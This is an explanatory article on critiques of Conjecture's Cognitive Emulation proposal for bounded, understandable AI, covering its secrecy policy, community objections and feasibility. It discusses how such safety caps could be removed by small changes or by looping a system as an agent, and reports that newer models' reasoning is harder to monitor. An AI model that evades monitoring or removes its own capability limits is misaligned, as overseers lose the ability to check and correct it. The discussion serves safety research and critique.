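# Criticisms of Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation agenda and its lack of published detail

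## What did Conjecture propose, and what did it leave out?

On 25 February 2023, the London company Conjecture published Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), a proposal for building advanced AI. AI developers usually train one large network to go from input to output without designing the steps in between. Conjecture considered such end-to-end systems dangerous because nobody can tell in advance what they will be able to do. It wanted to build AI out of understandable parts that reason roughly as a person would, and to keep the resulting system, "a CoEm", at about human ability. Conjecture kept most of the technical details to itself. Critics objected to this, and also doubted that anyone could build such a system or persuade the world to use it. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's founder and chief executive, announced that the company was winding down.

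### The company and its earlier work

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a research collective that trained and released open language models. At its launch, Conjecture (2022) said it chose to be a for-profit company with products so it could raise investment quickly. Its backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, but the founders kept complete control. The venture firm Plural, which invested through Ian Hogarth, lists Alfour as chief operating officer and Black as chief technology officer.

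Much of Conjecture's early research was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a trained network computes inside. This is difficult because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, reacted to both dog noses and metal poles. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing networks in terms of polytopes instead. These are regions of the space of possible inputs. Many networks divide that space into a huge number of them, and within any one the whole network reduces to a single simple (affine) function. The paper found that groups of polytopes could isolate one meaning where neurons and their combinations mixed several. A second project, described in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had more influence.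 The researchers made artificial data from known features, then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the data while penalising it for using many of its internal units at once. It recovered the known features. Results from a small real language model looked different enough that the researchers wanted more experiments before trusting them. The method was popular by 2025, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites the Conjecture report among its early sources, though it also found that standard quality scores were similar for untrained and trained networks.

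Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) called the current practical use of the polytope research "negligible" and conceded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Because funding was limited, Conjecture decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda.

CoEm followed three months later and changed Conjecture's approach as well as its research topic. At launch, the company had expected the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above) to come from ordinary machine learning, and had planned to study such models. Interpretability researchers try to understand a network after it has been trained. With CoEm, Conjecture proposed to build systems that would be easier to understand from the start.

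### The five ideas

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is subtitled "A Naive AI Safety Proposal", and much of its precise detail is in the footnotes. Conjecture did not claim to have invented the ideas and named several people and groups with similar ones, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought. The stated goal is a bounded system, one whose abilities people can predict and keep under a known limit. Conjecture thought building such a system would be far simpler than building an AGI that has the right goals.

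Conjecture's slogan was that it wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A program can reach grandmaster strength in many ways, and no one can tell from its rating which one it used. Conjecture cared about the method because someone who knows how a system wins also knows something about what else it could do by the same means.

Conjecture proposed logical rather than physical emulation. It used the word "emulation" as computer scientists do: a laptop can run an old console's games by reproducing what the console did, without copying its circuits. This differs from the economist Robin Hanson's "em", which is made by scanning a brain and simulating its neurons. A component of a CoEm could be a neural network or ordinary code, on two conditions. Its outputs and effects have to be what a human mind would logically produce, and it must not "leak", meaning that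 nothing unaccounted for happens in the background unless the builder has marked it. The model for this is the programming language Rust, which rules out unsafe memory access by default. A programmer who needs such access must label that code "unsafe", so readers know where to look for trouble.

People who favour ems trust them because they expect a faithful scan to produce a copy that acts like the person, even though nobody understands the copy's inner workings. Conjecture instead wanted a system that people could trust because they understood it directly.

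Conjecture proposed building CoEms with as little "Magic" as possible. Magic is its word for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most modern machine learning. In Conjecture's account, developers get new abilities by adding more Magic, putting ever more computing power into black boxes. CoEm builders would keep track of where any Magic they do use is and why it is there. Conjecture admitted that some would always remain.

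The post has no worked example, but suppose a hospital wants a system to choose a supplier. A language model extracts prices and delivery dates from the offers, and a short program then ranks the offers by rules that the hospital wrote. The designers know that the language model is Magic, so they check what it extracts against the documents. The ranking contains no Magic. An end-to-end system would instead take in the offers and return a supplier's name, perhaps with an explanation that might not match how it chose.

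The chess slogan is harder to interpret because Conjecture, in a footnote, counted much of human intuition as Magic too, since nobody understands it yet. A LessWrong commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, with a self-reported chess rating of about 1400, wrote that most of the skill lies in an opaque sense of which moves look good, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, seemed to play the same way. One amateur's introspection is weak evidence about how people play chess. But if the commenter is even roughly right, playing for human reasons and playing without Magic are separate demands. A builder could meet only one of them, and Conjecture did not say which matters more.

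**Predicting and bounding capabilities.** Researchers can use regularities called power laws to forecast fairly well how a network's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. Conjecture objected that these laws can't be used to predict which abilities will appear. It gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which people kept discovering new capabilities and failures they could not explain long after its release. A developer in that position cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. Conjecture hoped that builders who understood their system far better could say beforehand what it would be able to do and keep it within those limits. It did not argue that understanding a system's parts is enough to predict what the whole will do.

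**Staying in the human range.** Conjecture chose to limit CoEms to human-level ability because societies have long experience of what people can do and how to contain the damage when they do it badly, and because laws and regulations implicitly assume actors of roughly human capability. It did not think that people are inherently good or that human minds would stay sane under all conditions. Conjecture also proposed a test, which is that if CoEms replaced the people in any system, the system should keep working much as before. A footnote calls this a good way to tell whether someone is building a CoEm or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

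**Human-like corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets its users correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Conjecture observed that humans are "sorta, kinda, sometimes" corrigible. For example, employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Conjecture expected to get the same flexibility with little or no extra work by implementing human-like thinking while leaving out most of the emotions, values and desires.

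This last expectation conflicts with the plan to rely on human institutions, and the post does not resolve the conflict. Laws restrain people partly because people fear prison and care what their neighbours think. Conjecture acknowledged this in a footnote, which lists emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among those that lawmakers take for granted. Lawmakers did not plan for a worker without fears or desires, and such a worker might well fail the swap test.

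### How the parts fit together

Under the plan, builders use components they understand and keep the Magic small and labelled. This lets them predict what the system will be able to do and limit it to human level. At that level, existing laws, firms and habits of supervision remain adequate, and any failures should be of kinds people recognise. The system is also retargetable, so a careful user can apply it to many different problems.

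Conjecture most wanted to use CoEms for alignment research. It said that large numbers of capable, bounded systems could "vastly" speed up work on epistemology (here, roughly, better methods for finding things out) and on formal solutions that would hold even for AI much smarter than people. Conjecture hoped this would end what it called the acute risk period before anyone deployed the first AGI. CoEms are therefore meant for an intermediate stage. Their value depends on the claim that a system can be useful enough to advance alignment research while staying weak enough for ordinary human safeguards to work. The post contains little support for that claim beyond the observation that humans do research too.

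### What Conjecture conceded

Conjecture granted that CoEm is a slower path to AGI, and again used chess as a comparison. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of bespoke human work. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger and in some sense simpler. CoEm is like Deep Blue in this comparison. It is surprising that Conjecture volunteered this, because AI researchers often cite chess as a case where general methods and computing power beat hand-built knowledge. However, CoEm resembles Deep Blue only in the labour it requires. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so it, like AlphaZero, was not good at chess for the reasons a human player is.

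The proposal also does not protect against misuse. Conjecture wrote that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, but that CoEm would move us from a world where everything always blows up to one where "it is possible to not blow things up". The main text describes CoEms as designs that limit how intelligent and general a system can become, but another footnote amends "limit" to "allow the user to limit". On that reading, the limit lasts only as long as the user wants it.

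A CoEm would not be a fully aligned agent. Conjecture contrasted it with an AI that acts on "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from the alignment literature for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. People could in principle leave such an AI to look after their interests unsupervised, but they could not do that with a CoEm.

### What is missing

Early in the post, Conjecture announced that "we won't share much in terms of technical details for now", because most other actors were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. The post had gone through review under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which sets rules for findings that might speed up dangerous AI. Conjecture did publish a description of the properties a finished system should have.

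Conjecture's proposal includes no architecture. Conjecture wrote of "composing simpler systems" and of putting human knowledge back into the development process, but did not say what the simpler systems are, how many a CoEm needs or how they pass information to one another. Readers on LessWrong interpreted the plan differently. One guessed that it was to take language models apart with interpretability tools, leaving less and less Magic. Another pictured a set of smaller networks, each perhaps below 100 billion parameters, whose interaction would produce general intelligence. A commenter with a background in neuroscience took it for a version of "brain-like AGI", modelled on the circuitry of the human brain, despite Conjecture's statement that it did not care whether the underlying functions worked as they do in people.

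Conjecture also did not say which component of human reasoning it meant to reproduce first. Readers could not tell from the post what its staff would work on immediately after publication.

The post gives no test for whether a system is bounded. The swap test comes closest, but it compares behaviour in arrangements that already include humans, and a system could behave just like a person there while having abilities it didn't need to use. Showing that a limit holds would require a way to measure the most the system could do and a threshold to compare it with, and the post provides neither.

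Conjecture also gave no dates or milestones, although its plan depended on timing. It wanted CoEms to do their work before the first deployment of AGI, but accepted that they would take longer to build than its rivals' systems. It did not explain how the slower project would finish in time.

Finally, Conjecture did not demonstrate CoEm, even on a small scale. The sparse autoencoder report was explicitly preliminary, but it tested its method on a toy problem with a known answer and scored how close the method came. A comparable demonstration for CoEm might have been a program that plays a simple game by steps a human player would recognise, together with a correct prediction of which positions it would misplay.

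## Can outsiders judge a proposal whose details are private?

Readers who complained in 2023 that Conjecture had said too little about CoEm made three different criticisms. Some found the proposal vague because it described what a finished system should be like but not how to build one. Others said they could not verify it because Conjecture had published no result to check. A third group objected that researchers elsewhere could not use any of it in their own work. Conjecture could have made the proposal less vague with a few pages of explanation, and it could have let trusted outsiders check its results in confidence. But researchers elsewhere could not have built on the work until Conjecture published some of it.

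### The complaints on LessWrong

One LessWrong commenter was glad that Conjecture had posted its proposal but disliked the post because it gave too little detail to show whether the proposal was good and skipped most of the questions that would decide whether it could work. Another user, Garrett Baker, asked for a concrete research path. Baker found the idea acceptable in principle but expected alignment problems to turn up once someone tried to carry it out. The main trouble with a vague proposal is that outsiders can't look for such problems in advance. "Compose simpler systems" is so general that it can hardly be wrong, and Conjecture's critics had no diagram of what the components pass to each other that they could check for mistakes.

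Another commenter wrote that the text "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", while accepting that Conjecture might have a secret method. Outsiders could not tell from the post, because a company could have published it with or without a working method. A reader who compared CoEm with other plans for assembling AI from many components added that such systems aren't automatically easier to understand or correct. A developer has to show that a specific architecture has these advantages.

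The complaint about isolation came from a commenter who said the announcement "massively" lowered their expectations of Conjecture. The commenter thought a small organisation is useful mainly when it makes parts that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with interpretability. They saw CoEm as unconnected to anyone else's work, so it would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. There is some evidence that Conjecture's interpretability work was useful to others. A researcher who later defended Conjecture said that its short reports on sparse coding, the work behind its sparse autoencoders, had led several independent researchers to change direction. Even willing readers had nowhere to start with CoEm. The reader who took the agenda to be interpretability work asked which papers a study group should read. The only result that reader had examined closely was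 a clear match only for single-layer linear models, which are nothing like a large language model.

Someone replied that an approach which is "not obviously bad, and really different" deserves credit, because researchers tend to neglect projects that will either fail or succeed hugely. That is a fair defence of choosing CoEm as a topic, but it doesn't justify working in isolation, since even a failed project can help other people if its researchers publish what they tried.

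### Questions and a partial answer

On 9 March 2023, twelve days after the proposal appeared, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) listed their questions about it in *Questions about Conjecure's [sic] CoEm proposal*, after a few hours of discussion with a third reader. They asked what the building blocks would be, what past work had shown that people could build powerful systems they understood, and what would count as a CoEm experiment. They suspected that the passage on minimising Magic contained the real substance, but said Conjecture had barely explained it.

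Other questions concerned what the claims meant. If neuroscientists completely understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but perhaps not what the same brain will do at thirty. The authors asked whether Conjecture's understanding of a CoEm would have the same limit. They also asked what it means to say that humans are retargetable. A dictator may manage to change what a citizen wants, but it is very hard to do the same to a neighbour who is as clever and powerful as you are, and often you change only the neighbour's incentives. Finally, they asked how many technical researchers Conjecture had, what share of them would work on CoEm, and whether the plan required governments to ban Magic.

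Leahy called these "great questions" and said that Conjecture was collecting others from the community and planned to answer them in a post within a couple of weeks. Mikhail Samin, another reader, later asked under the same post whether Conjecture still planned to do this, and got no reply. Another post, *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal*, followed in April.

Leahy did say more that month in a long podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes several of his answers. He named "doing science" and "running a company" as uses for a CoEm. He said he was aiming for conditional safety, in which a responsible user who follows the exact protocol can have the system do "extremely crazy things"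 without getting killed. He said he would use a CoEm to produce enormous economic value and trade it with everybody, asking in return that they not build AGI, and that Conjecture would work closely with governments and intelligence services to keep the system secure.

This partly answered the March question about coordination, since Leahy evidently expected to need both governments and the consent of his rivals. It also turned a list of desired properties into something closer to a strategy. He added much less about how to build the system. The *Response* observed that Conjecture had said little about this beyond its plan to separate a system into small modules that communicate in ways people can inspect. The writer had to invent an example, which may or may not resemble what Conjecture had in mind. In it, a coordinating language model is deliberately not trained on code and must ask for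 software in plain English, so that a person or a specialised model can write it to a readable specification.

The lack of detail about Leahy's protocol is the bigger gap. If a CoEm is safe only when users follow the protocol, the protocol is part of the safety case, and outsiders need to know roughly what it forbids. Running a company is an open-ended job, and the *Response* said it was unclear how a CoEm would do it more safely than a black box would. It concluded that people would have to accept without checking that a locked-away CoEm is safe, as they already do with other developers' models.

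### The case for secrecy

In the same interview, Leahy gave probably the best argument for withholding the method. He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent "by just, like, changing variables", and said that in that case "you die". If so small a change is enough, instructions for building a safe CoEm would also let a competitor build a lethal one, by copying the components and leaving out the limits.

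One commenter asked why Conjecture would not want everyone to have its methods for controlling powerful AI. CoEm was a way of building capable AI, not a control that developers could attach to the models they already had, so a company racing towards AGI might well find it useful for reasons unrelated to safety. The *Response* raised the concern that even news of a working CoEm would lead others to replicate it with less caution.

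Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, thought this reasoning clashed with the rest of the proposal. Conjecture relied on society's experience of building safe and beneficial systems out of people, yet it kept its methods secret because companies made of people were racing to build dangerous AI. Both claims can be true, since laws may restrain an individual worker better than they restrain a race between companies, but companies would be the ones running CoEms.

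Conjecture had set out its rules for secrecy the year before in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which sorted projects into three levels. Staff could discuss a secret project only with individuals on a written list, a private one only with specified groups, such as the whole company or another alignment organisation, and a public one with anyone. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything. Alfour was next in line for the post, followed by Black.

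Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, in the version on its website, included a calculation to show why the company did not simply trust its employees with secrets. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 74%. Conjecture therefore also kept projects separate inside the company. Staff were to practise "meta-honesty", which meant admitting when asked directly that they were withholding something and explaining why. Ideally, though, nobody would learn how many secret projects existed unless they needed to know.

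The rules made it much easier to make a project secret than to lift the secrecy. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. A secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. To make a private project public, Conjecture needed the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. It was considering alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano for this role but had not yet confirmed anyone. One reader noticed that secrecy became harder to relax as more people learned the secret. Conjecture thought this caution was worth its drawbacks because a leak is irreversible and could be catastrophic. But the caution also holds back harmless material, and Conjecture acknowledged that sharing information makes people better at alignment research.

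The benefit of keeping ideas private depends on whether others would soon have found them anyway. Leahy gave an example from his own experience in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). AutoGPT runs a language model in a loop, so that the model sets itself tasks, uses tools such as web search and plans its next step from the results. Leahy said such systems had worried him greatly for years and that he had mostly kept quiet about them. Then other people built and released one. "Joke's on me," he said, "might as well talk about it." He also called the idea "pretty obvious once you see it". Secrecy protects obvious ideas least, so this case is weak evidence about the value of withholding a difficult method that only Conjecture had. But readers could not tell whether CoEm contained such a method.

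### What Conjecture could have shared

The policy applied only to direct hazards concerning AGI capabilities. Most of its examples concern ways to train networks faster, though one is broad enough to cover revealing an interest in using a known technique for that purpose. Much of what readers asked for falls outside the policy. Conjecture could have said what share of its researchers worked on CoEm, or explained what it meant by "retargetable", without helping anyone train a model.

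Conjecture could also have published its tests. Outsiders can compare a system's failures with its developers' written predictions without knowing how the system works. Rivals would learn what Conjecture was measuring, but that seems a small loss compared with the benefit to everyone trying to judge the claim.

It is harder to judge whether Conjecture should have published its failed attempts. Reports of failures save time for anyone who reads them, including competing companies. But Conjecture's main rivals were scaling up end-to-end systems, so they would have gained little from learning that, for example, a particular way of splitting a reasoning task into readable steps had lost too much accuracy, while researchers who wanted more understandable systems would have gained quite a lot. Of all the details, Conjecture had the best reason to withhold the architecture itself, at least if it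 worked.

Conjecture could have asked outside reviewers to assess the private details, since its rules allowed outsiders on the list of people who knew a secret. It thanked external reviewers of the CoEm post, but did not name them or say whether they had assessed the method or only the risk of publishing the text. Readers would have learned much more from a named reviewer's statement that a design existed and had passed a specified test, though this would not have satisfied those who wanted details they could build on.

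*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) criticises Conjecture's infohazard policy because it leaves the coordinator to assign information to levels at their own discretion and does not hold them accountable for mistakes. It calls the policy's naivety understandable, since no other company had released an explicit infohazard policy. The policy did provide for Alfour to judge the case if anyone suspected Leahy of leaking on purpose, and it let employees propose changing a project's level. But it gave outsiders no way to challenge a coordinator who withheld too much.

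*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for infohazards can become "a cover for selective opacity" if there is no procedure for applying it. It proposes that a committee decide on each restriction, with a named external reviewer for the more consequential claims. The committee would sign a public log recording what kinds of material it had withheld and when it would reconsider. Such an entry for CoEm would have given readers a date on which to ask again without revealing anything technical, though it would be unfair to fault Conjecture for missing a standard proposed three years later.

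### Judging research by its results

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "Omega". They considered most of its public research low in quality and thought that all of it combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a full conference paper. They wrote that much of it consisted of isolated observations that nobody had followed up or tested in other settings. Because CoEm looked "incredibly ambitious" to them and would take huge amounts of effort and talent, they thought the details of Conjecture's plan for carrying it out mattered more than usual. They urged the company to publish more of those details or, where there were specific hazards, share them with a few trusted researchers. They also pointed out that only Leahy could see all of Conjecture's work, which might leave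 its own staff unable to judge the strategy.

The critics printed Conjecture's reply in full. In it, the company's executives called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer point by point. They agreed that Conjecture's research output had been weak, as they had already said publicly, but objected that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. The critics answered that little public information about that direction existed. They were right, because Conjecture could reasonably keep CoEm private but could not then fault outsiders for focusing on its older work.

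Conjecture also said it had been unusually open about its strategy, which it had discussed in August 2022 with about fifteen grantmakers and the team of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder. It described this as a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had gone through. That may be true, but the discussions took place six months before Conjecture announced CoEm, so they can't replace a review of it.

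A commenter with no stake in Conjecture raised a better objection. The commenter argued that some research aims for rare successes, and most of its results before then will look unimpressive. Criticising a laboratory for weak early results therefore pushes researchers towards small, safe projects. The commenter also thought it unfair to hold Conjecture's reports to the standard of conference papers, because Conjecture had labelled most of them preliminary. Another commenter replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success from one team and not another. The critics thought $10 million and a staff of about twenty was a lot to devote to speculation alone.

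The defender answered that people should judge the process that generates the results. That seems right for high-risk research in general, and it would have been a good way to assess Conjecture's interpretability work, because the reports show what the researchers tried and why. For CoEm, outsiders could see neither the results nor the process. The defender admitted to not knowing much about it either, and took this as a reason to make weaker claims about the company. The lack of information is equally a reason not to count CoEm in the company's favour.

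## Could such a system be built, kept within limits and kept competitive?

Outsiders could not inspect Conjecture's method, but they could ask whether any method would achieve the company's goals. Such a method would have to produce a capable system from understandable parts, keep it at roughly human ability, and do so early enough for people to choose it over ordinary AI.

### Building it

One commenter on Conjecture's post thought a CoEm would be harder to build than any other kind of AGI because it resembled the hand-designed AI of the decades before deep learning. The commenter wrote that this approach "didn't work at all until they decided to switch to Magic". A few people, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, still pursued it, but the commenter had seen nothing from them that came close to deep learning.

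This history counts against a system that people write entirely by hand, which isn't quite what Conjecture wanted. In his June 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Leahy described a CoEm as software that combines neural networks with many other pieces. He called fast, intuitive thinking "horrifically complicated" and guessed that reproducing it cleanly would take 50 years of research. But he thought large language models already captured most of what he needed from intuition, so a CoEm could use them for that and do its slower, explicit reasoning in a form people can follow.

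Using language models makes the project much more plausible, but it brings back a lot of the Magic. Copying human skill might bring it back even without them. The amateur chess player who commented on the proposal had learned from tactics puzzles and many games, and could only partly explain good moves, and only afterwards. If most human skill is like that, a faithful copy of it will be mostly opaque. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, made a similar point about scientific researchers, who often follow a hunch they can't justify and work out the step-by-step argument later, when they have to defend the result.

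Leahy largely agreed, but thought people overrate the hunches. Most science and engineering, he argued, happens on paper, in tools and between people, who can pass on only what they can put into language. He didn't know how all of his own computer worked, he said, but he could ask the engineers, study transistor physics and read the source code, and he would never reach a step that no human could follow. He wanted a CoEm to give a similar record, which he called a "causal trace", with each answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could also explain its answers, but a user who deleted the explanation and asked again would often get a completely different one. A causal trace would contain the steps that had actually led to the answer, and the user could open any step to see the facts and inferences behind it.

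The computer is a partial answer to Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, who asked for past examples of powerful systems that people understand. However, it shows only that people can check and teach a finished design. The engineers also had to think of the design, and they may not be able to explain how they did. Similarly, many traces in a CoEm would end at a step where a language model suggested something. That is acceptable for a proof, which anyone with the right training can check without knowing where the idea came from. It is much less reassuring when the CoEm is running a company, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

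How much Conjecture's proposal to keep track of Magic helps depends on how much Magic the system contains. The reader who pictured components of up to 100 billion parameters noted that this was the scale of the leading models of the day. If such a component is labelled Magic, users learn which part nobody understands, but little else. The same reader warned that printing out a system's plans is not enough to make it interpretable.

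The commenter with a neuroscience background defended Conjecture on other grounds, arguing that builders could read every connection in a CoEm, edit it, wipe its memory, restore an earlier state and run it through the same test thousands of times. These are advantages over a human worker, because nobody can do this with a human brain. But developers can also do it with an ordinary language model, yet Leahy described such a model as billions of numbers whose meaning is an unsolved scientific problem. Any advantage CoEm has over language models, its actual competitors, therefore has to come from readable links between its parts.

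Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain large models completely. Anthropic's team had long tried to break models down into understandable pieces and describe how the pieces interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that over the previous year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety within 18 months, partly because investigators need to find out why current models misbehave. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

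This doesn't refute CoEm, because Conjecture wanted systems that are understandable by design. But it offers less help to a CoEm that gets its intuition from large language models, and those models are becoming harder to follow. Lindsey also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Swapping in a stronger model would therefore improve the component, but might leave more of the reasoning out of the trace.

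### Keeping it at human level

Even if Conjecture had built components that each think like a person, a system made of them could still do far more than a person can. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the whole system around it. Software that lets the model act as an agent can add abilities, and monitoring its reasoning can take some away, so what happens in the world depends on the whole system.

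Copying and speeding up a CoEm would have a large effect even if no copy did anything a person could not do. Suppose a company ran 100 copies, each as able as a good human researcher but 50 times as fast. If they kept human hours, about 2,000 a year, they would do 5,000 person-years of work annually. Running them for all 8,760 hours in a year would raise the total to almost 22,000, though time spent waiting for experiments or customers would lower it. Existing law is adequate for the many firms with 5,000 employees, but these copies would all have the same blind spots, and each would do 50 years of thinking between annual audits. If a reviewer could check ten hours of CoEm work in an hour, even the lower total would require 500 full-time reviewers.

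A critic on LessWrong argued that Conjecture faces a dilemma. A single human-level system running at human speed would hardly be worth building, since you can hire a person instead, and it could no more solve alignment than one person can. A thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would be a completely different AI system, which would itself have to be aligned. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the two cases differ a millionfold in the work done and a system could run anywhere between them. But Conjecture never said where in that range its systems should run, or why the amount of work needed for alignment research would also be safe.

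Leahy proposed limiting how clever a CoEm is, but not how much thinking it does. He conceded to Clearer Thinking that "no smarter than a human" was a poor description, since a system that never sleeps is already superhuman in one respect. He wanted a CoEm to give its user the equivalent of 1,001 human-level minds, not one mind a thousand times smarter, and he did not want it to be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. But earlier in the same interview, he had said that a thousand sociopathic von Neumanns would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start World War III.

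Unlike those von Neumanns, who pursue goals such as making money, a CoEm is supposed to only reason and leave the acting to its user. Its safety therefore depends on its staying passive as well as on the cap on its cleverness. Leahy thought the passivity would be easy to undo. Someone could run the system in a loop, as AutoGPT does with a language model, and tell it to build nanotechnology, at which point "you die". He expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often make such a system stronger, which would give users a motive to do it.

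*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* compared the system Leahy described to an all-powerful genie in handcuffs, locked in a vault guarded by "the good guys". The comparison gives too little weight to the trace, which would let users see how the system had reached its answers. But it is a fair description of the cap, because according to Leahy a small change would remove it.

The upper limit of human ability is also unclear. Another commenter pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. A CoEm with decades of thinking time might discover similar tricks. Its supervisors could then be like someone looking into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics. The commenter therefore wanted people to work out how to correct CoEms before building them.

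Conjecture hoped that existing institutions would contain whatever went wrong with human-level systems. Wei Dai replied that we don't know how to build a corporation, let alone an economy, whose leaders won't race towards dangerous AI. Someone answered that institutions have improved greatly since Victorian times, since food companies no longer routinely and knowingly poison their customers and medicine now does more good than harm. Another reader countered with a growing list of drugs that had been withdrawn from the market. Both readers have a point, but food and medicine became safer over generations, as people noticed harm and changed the rules. Institutions could learn to manage CoEms in the same way only if the early failures were small and left time to react. A company that used CoEms to do thousands of person-years of work in a year might not leave them much time.

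Mateusz would limit AI by subject instead of by human ability. A bounded system should be strong in the skills its job needs and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It understands the scientific literature but not human psychology, and it lacks the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. A trusted outsider, or a conventional program, approves every experiment first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is an existing system of this general kind.

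Testers would probably find such limits easier to check, because they could look for particular forbidden skills. But the approach rules out automating alignment research as a whole, the job Conjecture most wanted CoEms to do. Mateusz argues that builders must understand a field well before they can bound a system's effects in it, and would allow only subtasks that people can reliably check. Keeping skills apart may also be getting harder. In early 2025 Mateusz could cite OpenAI's o1 as evidence that general knowledge doesn't bring every ability with it, since o1 answered doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. Mateusz left open how long such gaps would last.

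### Time and rivals

The neuroscience-trained commenter had once considered doing something like CoEm, but believed in 2023 that it was too late. The commenter told Conjecture that the project would take about 10 to 15 years, and expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about 5 years. By those estimates, somebody would have to hold dangerous AI back for 5 to 10 years, and for longer if the CoEms then needed time to do their alignment research. The commenter thought there might be a few years between the first dangerous system and a catastrophe, which would reduce the delay needed, but still said that a plan that ignored the shortage of time was "unhelpfully missing the point".

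These are one person's guesses, and the estimate of 10 to 15 years may not apply to Conjecture's project. The commenter had in mind AI modelled on the brain's circuits, which needs people who know both neuroscience and large-scale computing, whereas Conjecture meant to take its most difficult component from existing language models. The commenter also thought that two or three years might be enough with hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, though Conjecture had nothing like those resources. CoEm might therefore have taken much less than a decade. But Conjecture had conceded that CoEm was the slower path to AGI, so whichever estimate is right, it needed its rivals to be delayed unless they got stuck.

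A different critic said that a competitor to mainstream AI should have started seven years earlier. Someone replied that a latecomer to the race to sequence the human genome used another technology and finished at about the same time as the original project. That is roughly right. The latecomer, Celera, entered in 1998, eight years after the public Human Genome Project began, and the two announced draft sequences together in June 2000. But Celera caught up because its method was faster and it could use data the public project had released. Conjecture's method was slower. The genome also stayed the same length, while AI developers keep improving their systems, so a CoEm that matched last year's best model would still be behind.

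The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how fast AI agents have improved. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI assembled 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept what an AI agent delivered. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, more than six times the best score from less than nine months earlier.

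Better models account for only part of the rise. By July the testers had added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. They also let Fable 5, whose output costs more, spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for other models. A high score on the index also doesn't make a model a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

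The scores show how far a slow project can fall behind while its builders are still working, though not whether anyone can build a CoEm. Conjecture could have kept up to some extent by using its rivals' newest models as components, but each one would have brought in more Magic. The second agent is also relevant to the limits Conjecture wanted, because the Center for AI Safety credited it with turning extra spending into better work. Arranging models in a loop can therefore apparently make a system more capable without improving any of its parts.

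### Getting others to use it

One commenter asked Conjecture whether users would prefer a CoEm to an end-to-end system and, if not, whether the company was counting on lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Selling a better product would be simplest, and a hospital or bank might well pay extra for answers with a reliable record of how they were reached. Another reader suggested finding out how Microsoft came to release Sydney, the erratic chatbot in its Bing search engine, and what would have persuaded its managers to choose a CoEm.

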